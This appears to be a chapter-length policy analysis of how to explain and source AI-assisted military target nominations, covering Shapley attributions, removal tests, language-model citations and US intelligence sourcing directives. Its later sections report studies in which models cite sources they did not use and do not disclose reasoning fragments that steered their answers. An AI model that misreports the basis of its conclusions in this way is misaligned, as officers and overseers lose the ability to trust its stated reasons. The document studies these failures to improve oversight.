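Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the properties that make this division unique. The credits add up to the whole payout, inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, and an input that never changes v gets none. When two games are added together, each input's credit in the combined game is the sum of its credits in the two games.

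For the walled compound, v(S) can be the probability of rockets that Bayes' rule gives for the reports in S.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Shapley credit, in percentage points | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 6 | +33 | 43% |
| Human report | 4 | +25 | 53% |
| Model score | 5 | +29 | 47% |
| Image | 1/3 | −16 | 93% |

Apart from rounding, the credits add up to the 72-percentage-point difference between 10% and 82%. They also show that the image counted against the nomination.

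Recalculating without a report is easy with Bayes' rule because the analyst can omit that report's likelihood ratio. Most trained models require a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what to substitute for a missing one.

### Two ways to fill in an absent input

The marginal rule draws the missing values from the overall data and ignores the inputs that are known. The conditional rule draws them only from cases consistent with the known inputs. If f is the model, x_S the known values and X_rest the missing ones, then:

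marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all cases

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over cases in which the inputs in S equal x_S

The rules agree when the inputs are independent, but intelligence inputs often share an origin. Suppose a model takes two sources as input and returns the value of source 1. The sources are jointly normal, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Today both have a value of 2. Given the value of one source, the expected value of the other is 0.9 times that value.

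| Known inputs | Output, marginal rule | Output, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Source 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Source 2 only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each credit is the average of two changes:

marginal, source 1: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2

marginal, source 2: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0

conditional, source 1: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1.8) = 1.1

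conditional, source 2: ½ × (1.8 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.9

Under the conditional rule, a source that the model never used gets 45% of the credit. An officer who saw credits of 1.1 and 0.9 would probably think the model had weighed the two sources about equally. The marginal credits of 2 and 0 describe the model correctly, but an officer could take them to mean that source 2 has no bearing on the target, although it predicts the output almost as well as source 1.

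Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal rule in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a similar example in which two inputs are always equal. They treat the model as a mechanism and ask how its output would change if somebody set an input by hand. Setting source 2 by hand doesn't change the output, so it should get no credit. They were objecting to the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. That theory defined v with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation.

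Aas and colleagues take the opposite view. They warn that Kernel SHAP, a version that fills in absent inputs as if they were independent, can give very wrong explanations. In their simulation with three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, every alternative they tried beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. But they measured accuracy as closeness to the conditional values, so the result shows which methods estimate those values well. It doesn't show whether an officer should want those values.

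Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional credits depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants tried to lower their predicted risk of default by changing the inputs with the most credit. Marginal credits worked much better, because some inputs with high conditional credit had little effect on the model's output. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to recover those genes from a model's explanations. Conditional credits found more of the 40 genes.

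The marginal rule therefore suits an officer who asks what the model used. The conditional rule comes closer to what the evidence supports, but it cannot establish that one source corroborates another. Two sources may have a correlation of 0.9 because both observe real rockets, or because one copies the other. The input data and the credits can look the same in both cases.

### Identical predictions with different explanations

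When inputs are perfectly correlated, a model's weights can change without changing its predictions. For example, if sources 1 and 2 always have the same value and a model adds them using weights that sum to 1, its output equals that value however the weight is divided between them.

| Weights on sources 1 and 2 | Output when both read 2 | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|---|
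| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 2 | 6 and −4 | 1 and 1 |

No test on these data can distinguish the four models, but judging by the marginal credits, source 2 is irrelevant in one model, decisive in another and contrary evidence in the last. The conditional credits are the same for all four, so they cannot show which source a model depends on. This dependence would matter once the sources disagreed, for example because an adversary had learned to fake source 1. The fake would completely determine the first model's output and have no effect on the third's.

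*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the two rules can give values that differ by any factor when inputs are perfectly correlated, and calls a Shapley value reported without its rule "an underdetermined quantity". A targeting display that used these values to show how much each source contributed would also need to show which rule produced them.

Chance can also decide which of two correlated inputs a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

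- It is faithful, so an input with more credit in a model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when developers retrain the model.
- It is complete, so it contains no ties.

The proof is short. If training can produce one model that relies more on the intercept and another that relies more on the informant, any fixed ranking without a tie is wrong for one of them. The researchers verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the credits over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but equally informative inputs then tie.

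Two retrained versions of a model may really use different inputs, so the credits given to each source can still be correct for an officer who asks what the current model used. The danger is that somebody copies "mainly based on the intercept" into a target folder as though it described the evidence, when the same four reports might produce "mainly based on the informant" after the next software update.

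Duplicate reports change the credits as well, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show. Suppose that the staff have only the intercept and the human report on the compound. Together these give 73%, with credits of 36 points for the intercept and 27 for the informant. Then a second agency's copy of the informant's report arrives. A program that recognises the copy keeps the probability at 73%, but the conditional rule now treats the copy as another player:

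| Input | Credit without the copy | Credit with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 36 | 38 |
| Informant's report | 27 | 12 |
| Copy of the report | | 12 |

The informant matters as much as before, but in a list sorted by credit, the intercept now looks three times as important as either version of his report. If a hundred reports came from one man, like Curveball's, each could look negligible.

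Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22". The conditional rule requires a model of how all the inputs relate to one another, while the marginal rule tests the program on combinations that never occur. For example, it might pair an intercept about rockets with call data from a phone that was switched off. The program has learned nothing about such cases, so its outputs may be arbitrary, but they still affect the credits. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved well on artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

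### What the credits cannot reveal about a model's behaviour

A credit is easy to misread even with one input and no correlation. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a credit of +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower it, but a reader might take the positive credit to mean that a higher x would raise it.

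*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, someone who sees only the credits it assigns to inputs may do no better than random guessing at how the model responds when an input changes. A method is complete if the credits add up to the model's output minus its average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the credit from its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline.

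This is because the credits also depend on how the model behaves far from the case in question. A flexible enough model can combine any behaviour near this case with any credit. Two programs could therefore give the intercept the same credit even if a slight change to the intercept would alter the score in only one of them.

A theorem about the worst case might matter little in practice, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets. They used the credit each method assigned to an input to predict whether raising that input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output, sometimes did better on tabular data, but none of the methods tested worked well on images.

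These results concern modest changes to one input, but an officer is more likely to ask what would change if a whole report were removed. They also do not apply to a plain weighted sum, for which the credits describe the model correctly. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that, for some functions, exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. An officer therefore cannot safely skip a report because its credit is low, though a high credit is still a reason to open it.

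### Grouping inputs by source

Some of these problems are smaller if the method gives credit to groups of inputs instead of individual ones. For example, a phone's call pattern, location and contacts all come from one collection system, and an officer may care more about that system than about each input. The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates the credit for each group in a list that the user supplies.

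Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe two ways to assign credit to groups. One treats each group as a single player, and the other, the Owen value, divides credit among the groups and then among the members of each group. They warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable, because a new grouping changes the game. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, likewise find that the Owen value's usefulness depends critically on how the user defines the groups. They worked mainly on images, where common ways of dividing a picture into regions broke the consistency the method needs.

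For targeting, it would be useful to group reports that have a common origin. If the compound's model score came from the intercept, the two belong in the same group, but a display that sorted inputs into signals, human reports, images and models would separate them.

*RelShap* (2026) accounts for dependence between inputs in another way. In its worked case, a model adds two weighted inputs, the second calculated from the first. Under the paper's formula, half of the derived input's credit moves to the original. In a target nomination, this would move credit back towards the intercept, as an officer would want. But both approaches need somebody to enter the relationship between the inputs.

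### Removing a source and rerunning the model

An officer who wants to know whether the nomination would survive without a source can have the staff take it out and run the model again. Naudot and colleagues define the effect as:

effect of source i = v(all sources) − v(all sources except i)

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same general approach of deciding on the exact question, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it.

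Suppose a commander will approve a strike on the compound only if the estimate is at least 75%. The estimate falls to 43% without the intercept, 53% without the informant and 47% without the model score. The nomination therefore needs all three, so a serious doubt about any of them is enough to stop it. The commander can act on this more easily than on credits of 33, 25 and 29 points for the three sources.

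Removing a source can also distinguish cases that Shapley values do not. Suppose one program nominates a target if either of two sources reports it, and another program requires both. When both sources report, Shapley values give each source half of the credit in both programs. But if one source is removed, the first program still nominates the target and the second does not.

However, when the program accepts either source, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant although the nomination depends entirely on them. Kumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a beetle that has two mutations, either of which would lengthen its wings. Removing sources in combination solves this problem. Four reports have only 16 combinations, including all and none, but 20 reports have more than a million, so the staff could test just the pairs and any groups with a suspected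 common origin.

For the compound, if the program treats the model score as independent when it derives from the intercept, removing only one of them leaves the probability above 40%, but removing both lowers it to 13%. The staff therefore have to delete, as a group, everything that came from the suspect report, including scores, labels and, as in Kabul, interpretations that analysts would not have made without it.

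The person running the test must again choose what to put in place of a missing input. In the two-source example, replacing source 1 with its average gives an output of 0, while replacing it with the value that source 2 predicts gives 1.8. If the officer wants to know what the staff would have concluded without source 1, 1.8 is the better answer, because they would still have had source 2. The answer is 0 if the officer is worried that the program would fail when source 1 stops reporting and the software fills the gap with an average. Training the program to work with missing inputs avoids some of this difficulty, as does training a separate model on the remaining sources.

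Surviving the test does not make a nomination sound, because a deceiver may have fooled all the remaining sources too.

### Citations in language-model summaries

A language model that summarises a target folder can produce a written explanation with a citation for each claim. This is far easier to read than a list of credits. An officer can check each citation by opening the report, but the citations are often wrong.

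In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. More searching lowered this share. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

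Another language model did the checking, after people had reviewed 50–100 of its judgments. It counted uncertain cases as failures, which could make the figures too low, and newer models may do better. Results from other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a 2026 benchmark in which the best system scored 65% on citation quality. An evaluation by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

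A target folder is a closed set of documents, which should make citation easier than on the open web. Two tests on closed sets support this:

- *EVis+* (2026) describes a system that draws hypotheses from geoscience papers. An automatic check found 92.7% of 1,338 quoted passages in the papers, and the system had credited 95.4% of those to the right publication. About 88% therefore passed both checks, although the first one accepted fairly loose paraphrases.
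- *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) had models write reports on the contents of phones, which is closer to intelligence work. In a public test case, all three models recovered all 27 facts that the report should contain. But only 168 of the 189 citations that Gemini needed were valid, or 89%.

If 88% of citations are right and a summary has ten, the chance that all ten are right is about 28%, assuming the errors are independent. An officer would have to open every cited report to find the wrong citations, which would use up much of the time the summary saved.

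A correct citation may still name a report that the model did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then searches for a document that agrees. Similarly, a model that had learned during training that a site was a naval base could write "naval base" from memory and cite last week's report because it contains those words. The officer would then mistake information from the training data for last week's intelligence.

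Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citation can be changed. They gave a small model five passages, recorded its answer, and then copied four words of that answer into a passage it had not cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage describing the plot of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

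This happened for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions trained to search and to give correct answers did about as badly, so improving the answers did not make the citations more faithful. All four models had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The test also suggests that someone who can add a few words to a document might attract citations to it and so mislead an officer.

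*When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended action. Most citation tests omit the third question. For a strike, that question would cover the report's grade, age and independence from the other reports. *LaunderBench* (2026) does test independence, by inventing entities that no model can know about, giving the model chains of sources that lead back to a weak or circular origin, and counting how often the model presents the claim as established fact.

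### Reasons that a language model gives

A model can also describe how it reached a conclusion, but that description is more text from the same model and may leave out what decided the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a direct test in which researchers inserted fragments into models' written reasoning. Each fragment contained an instruction to leave out an expected answer, such as Einstein, and a justification. Some justifications were mild, and others declared hatred of humans. The fragments influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this when asked.

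The judges in *Lie to Me* (2026) accept a model's reasoning as faithful to a hint only if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer, so a passing mention is not enough. By this strict standard, a summary that lists an old database label among ten sources would fail if the label had determined the answer.

The staff can also apply the removal test here by deleting one report from the folder and asking for the summary again. They would need several summaries with the report and several without it, because a language model may word its conclusion differently each time. If the conclusion changes only when the report is missing, the report mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

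### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation could be imperfect and still help an officer reject more of the wrong nominations. The experiments that Kumar and colleagues review, from 2018 to 2020, give little support for this:

- Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.
- Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a simple model with its workings visible. They became better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
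- Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used SHAP. Many misunderstood what the values meant, but relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

None of these studies tested officers approving strikes, who have different training and much more at stake. The finding about data scientists is still discouraging, because they should understand the method better than most officers would.

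People also seem to trust an explanation that matches what they already believe. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important inputs matched their intuition. When one did not match, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math". In Kabul, a list with "careful loading" and "indirect route" at the top would have looked reasonable to the strike team.

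A command could test an explanation display before relying on it. It could have a group of officers review old nominations whose outcomes investigators have established, including some that were wrong, and show the display to only half the officers. It could then compare how many wrong nominations and how many correct ones each half rejects. Asking officers whether the display made them more confident would not show whether it improved their decisions, because an explanation can raise confidence in wrong nominations as well as correct ones.

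## US intelligence sourcing standards and machine-made nominations

A command can require staff to record the sources of each conclusion as they reach it, instead of trying to work out afterwards which reports a model relied on. US intelligence agencies have had such rules since 2007, in two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the quality of analysis, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations.

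If both standards applied to the nomination of the walled compound, an approving officer could trace each claim to a report and read how good that report was. But ODNI wrote the standards for intelligence assessments, and it is unclear how far they apply to targeting.

### Origins in the Iraq inquiries

In 2004, after inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act required reviews of whether intelligence products described how reliable their sources were, expressed uncertainty properly and separated information from analysts' assumptions. ODNI issued Directive 203 in June 2007 and Directive 206 that October. FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes ODNI's stated reason for structured sourcing, which was to help readers "better understand the quantity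 and quality of information underlying the analysis".

Some critics think Congress fixed the wrong problem, because politicians and managers caused the failures and analysts already followed most of the standards. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman review this argument in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* and quote a CIA official's reply to a colleague who doubted Curveball: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Better citations would not have changed that official's mind, but a good summary of sources could have shown policymakers how much the estimate depended on Curveball.

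The current version of Directive 203 dates from January 2015, and *IC Analytic Standards*, an official web page, lists June 2023 as the date of the directive's latest approval. Amendments have dealt with an ombuds office and annual training. Neither directive mentions AI. Both were still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in a copy from July 2026.

### Citations, descriptors and summary statements

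Under Directive 206, analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note gives the source's originator, its date of issue and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. It should cite the most original source suitable for analysis.

Analysts must also describe the source's quality in a short narrative called a source descriptor. It can cover the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. It is especially useful when the information is much older than the report containing it. In the earlier example, the informant saw the crates on 20 March but told his case officer on 8 June. The endnote would give the report's date, so the descriptor would have to supply the March date.

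A source summary statement assesses all the sources together and should explain which ones matter most to the main judgments and which corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them, so the part of the rules that deals most directly with corroboration is optional. Even an analyst who writes a statement can warn that sources share an origin only if somebody has noticed that they do.

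If a source, such as a web page or a chat session, changes or is not in permanent storage, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For products with a stated time horizon, the period can be up to five years. This rule would seem to cover a model score that changes daily. But a label in a target database can last ten years or more, so it could outlast the record of the score behind it.

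### Whether the directives cover targeting

Directive 206 defines an analytic product as something, including a database or graphic, that is created by an intelligence agency's analysts, reviewed by the agency and distributed outside it. However, its sourcing rules apply only to the types of product that the agencies have put on a central list, which does not appear to be public. Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), requires proper sourcing under Directive 206 for all analytic products. An agency that wanted to exempt a product from the sourcing rules could rely on the narrower wording of Directive 206.

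Directive 203 has no such list. It covers every analytic product from the intelligence agencies, but they can apply its standards to suit each product's purpose and deadline.

A target nomination probably falls outside both directives, because it comes from a military command rather than an intelligence agency. The agency reports it draws on may well be covered.

An entry in the official target database is a stronger candidate for coverage by the sourcing standards, because the DIA, which runs the database, is an intelligence agency and commands outside it use the entries. If the database is on the central list, the military label on the school in Minab should have had a citation.

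A model score is harder to classify. Nobody wrote it as an assessment, and Directive 206's definition of a source includes a data record, so an analyst could cite the score itself as a source. The endnote would then lead only to the score, even if the score came from an intercept the analyst had already cited. The directive's preference for the most original source favors tracing the score back to the intercept, but the directive phrases this as something analysts "should" do.

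### How the military's rules compare

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards for target development apply directly to nominations. Under these standards, analysts are to follow a separate sourcing directive, presumably Directive 206. That directive may therefore apply to target folders, although the sample folders do not meet its requirements.

| | Directives 203 and 206 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016 |
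|---|---|---|
| Link from claim to report | An endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source | A separate list of sources in the sample folders |
| Quality | A narrative about the source | A confidence level for each statement |
| Age | The date of issue, and a note if the information is much older | Each report's date, and the date somebody last revised the statement |
| Corroboration | An optional summary | No separate check |
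| Disagreement between agencies | Analysts should tell readers about significant differences | Votes and comments stay in the database |
| Outside review | ODNI grades a sample of finished products | Other agencies can vet a folder before a strike |

The military has the better system of outside review, since an agency can object in time to stop the strike. But this review, called vetting, is now optional, and it does not replace citations. An imagery agency can confirm that a building is at the location listed in the target folder without learning the source of the claim that it stores rockets.

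NATO doctrine uses a grade such as B2 where Directive 206 uses a narrative. Software can process the grade more easily, but an officer could not tell from "B2" that the informant had seen the crates only from the road. A folder could include both the grade and the narrative with little extra work.

British advice after the Iraq war closely resembles Directive 203. Marcoci and colleagues note that the UK's Iraq Inquiry told analysts to separate facts from opinion and to state how robust their evidence was. It also warned that supposition can turn into certainty through "constant repetition of received wisdom". Directive 203 contains a milder warning that earlier judgments should not unduly constrain analysis. The British wording better describes the repeated reviews of the old label at Minab.

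### Rules on AI since December 2024

Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to MeriTalk, the standard also covers generative AI tools. A score that a military model computes from classified intercepts would fall outside the standard's main subject.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more relevant. It requires the intelligence agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain accountable for their analysis and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's recommendations. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless operational or security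 reasons prevent it. A later amendment reflecting President Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity and gender left these rules in place.

Directive 505 covers AI that the intelligence agencies use or that others use on their behalf. It exempts AI that a department supplies to its own intelligence agency, but only if the AI is not for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks. DIA analysts who use Maven to assess a site therefore probably have to follow the traceability rule, but Central Command staff who use the same score may not have to.

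The word "practicable" is also open to broad interpretation. An agency could record every file that went into a neural network and still argue that it could not practicably establish which of them affected the network's output.

ODNI does not appear to have added AI to Directives 203 or 206 in 2025 or 2026. Intelligence leaders have put more emphasis on speed in their public statements. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying, "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Ratcliffe was talking about technology in general, not targeting.

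### The nine standards applied to the compound

Suppose fusion software combines the four pieces of evidence about the compound and reports an 82% probability of rockets. The table shows what each tradecraft standard in Directive 203 would require of the nomination.

| Standard | What the nomination would need | Whether the software could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe sources and methods | The origin, quality and age of each report | Yes, if it kept the links and grades |
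| 2. Express uncertainty | The probability and the reasons for doubt | The probability, yes; the reasons only if it kept the inputs |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The words "the long ones", apart from the view that they meant rockets | Only if staff stored the two separately |
| 4. Consider alternatives | Pipes, a staged target or a phone call from next door | Only alternatives that a person or a model had listed |
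| 5. Show relevance | What a strike would achieve | No, this needs an author |
| 6. Argue clearly | Why three reports outweigh the washing lines and the swing | It could show the weights, but somebody has to defend them |
| 7. Explain changes | Why an earlier 40% became 82% | Yes, if it kept the earlier version and its inputs |
| 8. Be accurate | A correct answer about the rockets | Yes, perhaps more often than a person could |
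| 9. Use visual information | A map or an image | Yes |

The software would only partly meet the second standard. Directive 203's fixed scale of words defines 80% to 95% as "very likely". The compound's probability is 93% without the image of the yard and 82% with it, so an officer who reads only "very likely" cannot tell that the image lowered the probability. A slightly less reliable informant would bring the probability down to 79%, which is "likely" on the same scale.

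The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Two compounds could each be given an 82% chance of holding rockets, with one estimate based on well-tested sources and the other on people nobody has assessed. A good analyst would express more confidence in the first estimate, but software that produces a single number for each compound cannot show this difference.

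McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, examines the third standard in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) with a hypothetical example that resembles the mistake in Kabul. A surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way up a one-way street and pull over. An AI tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and it should cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. In Kabul, the equivalent would have been to record "several stops" before "evasive route".

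The fifth and sixth standards depend most on having an author. If an officer asks why the washing lines have a likelihood ratio of 1/3 rather than 1/20, an analyst can describe other compounds and defend the estimate. If a model learned the weight, the available explanation is its training data. A language model can write a reason, but that reason may not be what determined its answer.

An analyst could solve this by adopting the score and taking responsibility for explaining it. McMahon proposes adding such a rule to Directive 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal deliberately excludes the large volume of data that AI may have processed beforehand, so it might not cover a classifier that only flagged the compound. McMahon also concedes that analysts may not know when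 AI produced the findings they are using.

### How consistently reviewers apply Directive 203

If two readers disagree about whether a folder meets the standards, an officer cannot rely on either reader's approval. In two studies, Marcoci and colleagues tested how consistently reviewers rate reports, using a version of ODNI's rating scale. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between reviewers.

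In the 2018 study, Marcoci and colleagues had 41 postgraduate students rate 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students rating each report. The students had half an hour to read the scale, and the reliability of their ratings was 0.29. A second group of 36 students first spent 45 minutes agreeing on scores for a practice report. On the ten reports that three of them rated, reliability was 0.61. The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because both figures have very wide margins of error. After the practice, the students still disagreed substantially about how well reports described their sources, which is the standard that matters most for attribution.

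In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues trained 15 reviewers for two hours and had each rate the same 64 reports.

| Number of reviewers whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

They recommend at least three reviewers, which supports having several agencies vet a folder rather than one officer reading it alone. But the reviewers in the study had backgrounds in the humanities, not intelligence, and the invented problems included all the information needed to solve them. Experienced officers might be more consistent, while real folders would probably be harder to judge.

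The reviewers also complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One felt it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could score better with an unexplained probability than with a badly explained one. Software could add headings and citations to thousands of nominations a day, which might raise their scores without improving the evidence.

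Comparing reports side by side may work better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), asked novices and experts which of two written arguments was better. Novices chose the argument with the more accurate solution 62% of the time and experts 74%. Pairs of novices agreed 71% of the time and pairs of experts 81%. A targeting board could rank folders this way, but the better of two folders may still be too weak to approve.

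### Whether good sourcing makes analysis more accurate

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies have used: whether a product met the standards, was accurate, and affected a decision. Riehle, a former manager of counterintelligence analysis at the Pentagon, finds problems with all three.

ODNI's graders score a random sample of products each year. Two people grade each product separately and then agree on a score, which a third person reviews. This is close to the minimum that Marcoci and colleagues recommend. But the graders normally leave out accuracy, the eighth standard, because it is difficult to determine. When ODNI did test accuracy in a 2016 review, 87% of the intelligence agencies' judgments about the future were accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence, even though both worked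 under Directive 203.

There is little public evidence that following the standards makes judgments more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues found one claim, by the historian Richard Immerman, that a small set of studies showed a correlation. They could not obtain the studies and did not test for a correlation themselves.

Accuracy should be easier to measure in targeting. Riehle borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a definite answer, and mysteries, such as what a foreign leader will decide. Whether a compound holds rockets is a puzzle. A command could inspect a sample of nominated sites, including some it decided not to strike, and check whether better-sourced nominations were right more often.

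Riehle's third test, whether the intelligence made a difference, is a poor guide to the quality of a nomination. A bad nomination can also make a difference, as the one that led to the strike on the school in Minab did.

### The case for and against applying the rules to mass targeting

The main argument for holding fused nominations to Directives 203 and 206 is that an approving officer needs the same information whether a person or a program combined the reports. Mistakes also do more harm in a nomination than in most assessments, so it is hard to justify requiring less sourcing for a proposed attack than for advice to a diplomat.

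Software could easily meet many of the requirements. Analysts must take their descriptions of intelligence sources from the original reports, and a program could copy those descriptions along with each report's date and identifier. Directive 206 anticipates electronic access to cited material in place of written references.

The objection is that analysts would still have to judge whether a nomination's sources are independent, which could take about as long as reading the raw reports. At Maven's pace, that reading would already need a large staff. Analysts under that much pressure might paste the same reassuring sentence into every folder, which would be worse than leaving the field blank.

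Intelligence can also be worthless if it arrives late. Directive 203 lists relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine standards, according to a Cipher Brief article that argues for modernising them. If a rocket launcher will drive away in 20 minutes, a perfectly sourced folder that takes an hour to prepare is of no use to the officer.

In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, ODNI lets an agency issue a covered product without full sourcing and add the rest within 30 days. That is reasonable for an assessment that readers can correct later. Sourcing added after a strike can help investigators, but it comes too late to protect the people who were hit.

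Urgency also differs between targets. The team in Kabul had eight hours and feared an imminent attack, so it could have used such an exception. The site in Minab had been in a database for years. A command could require complete sourcing for fixed sites before they go on a target list, and reserve the exception for targets likely to move. Staff with only a few minutes could still record each report's identifier, any contrary evidence and whether anyone had checked if the reports shared an origin.
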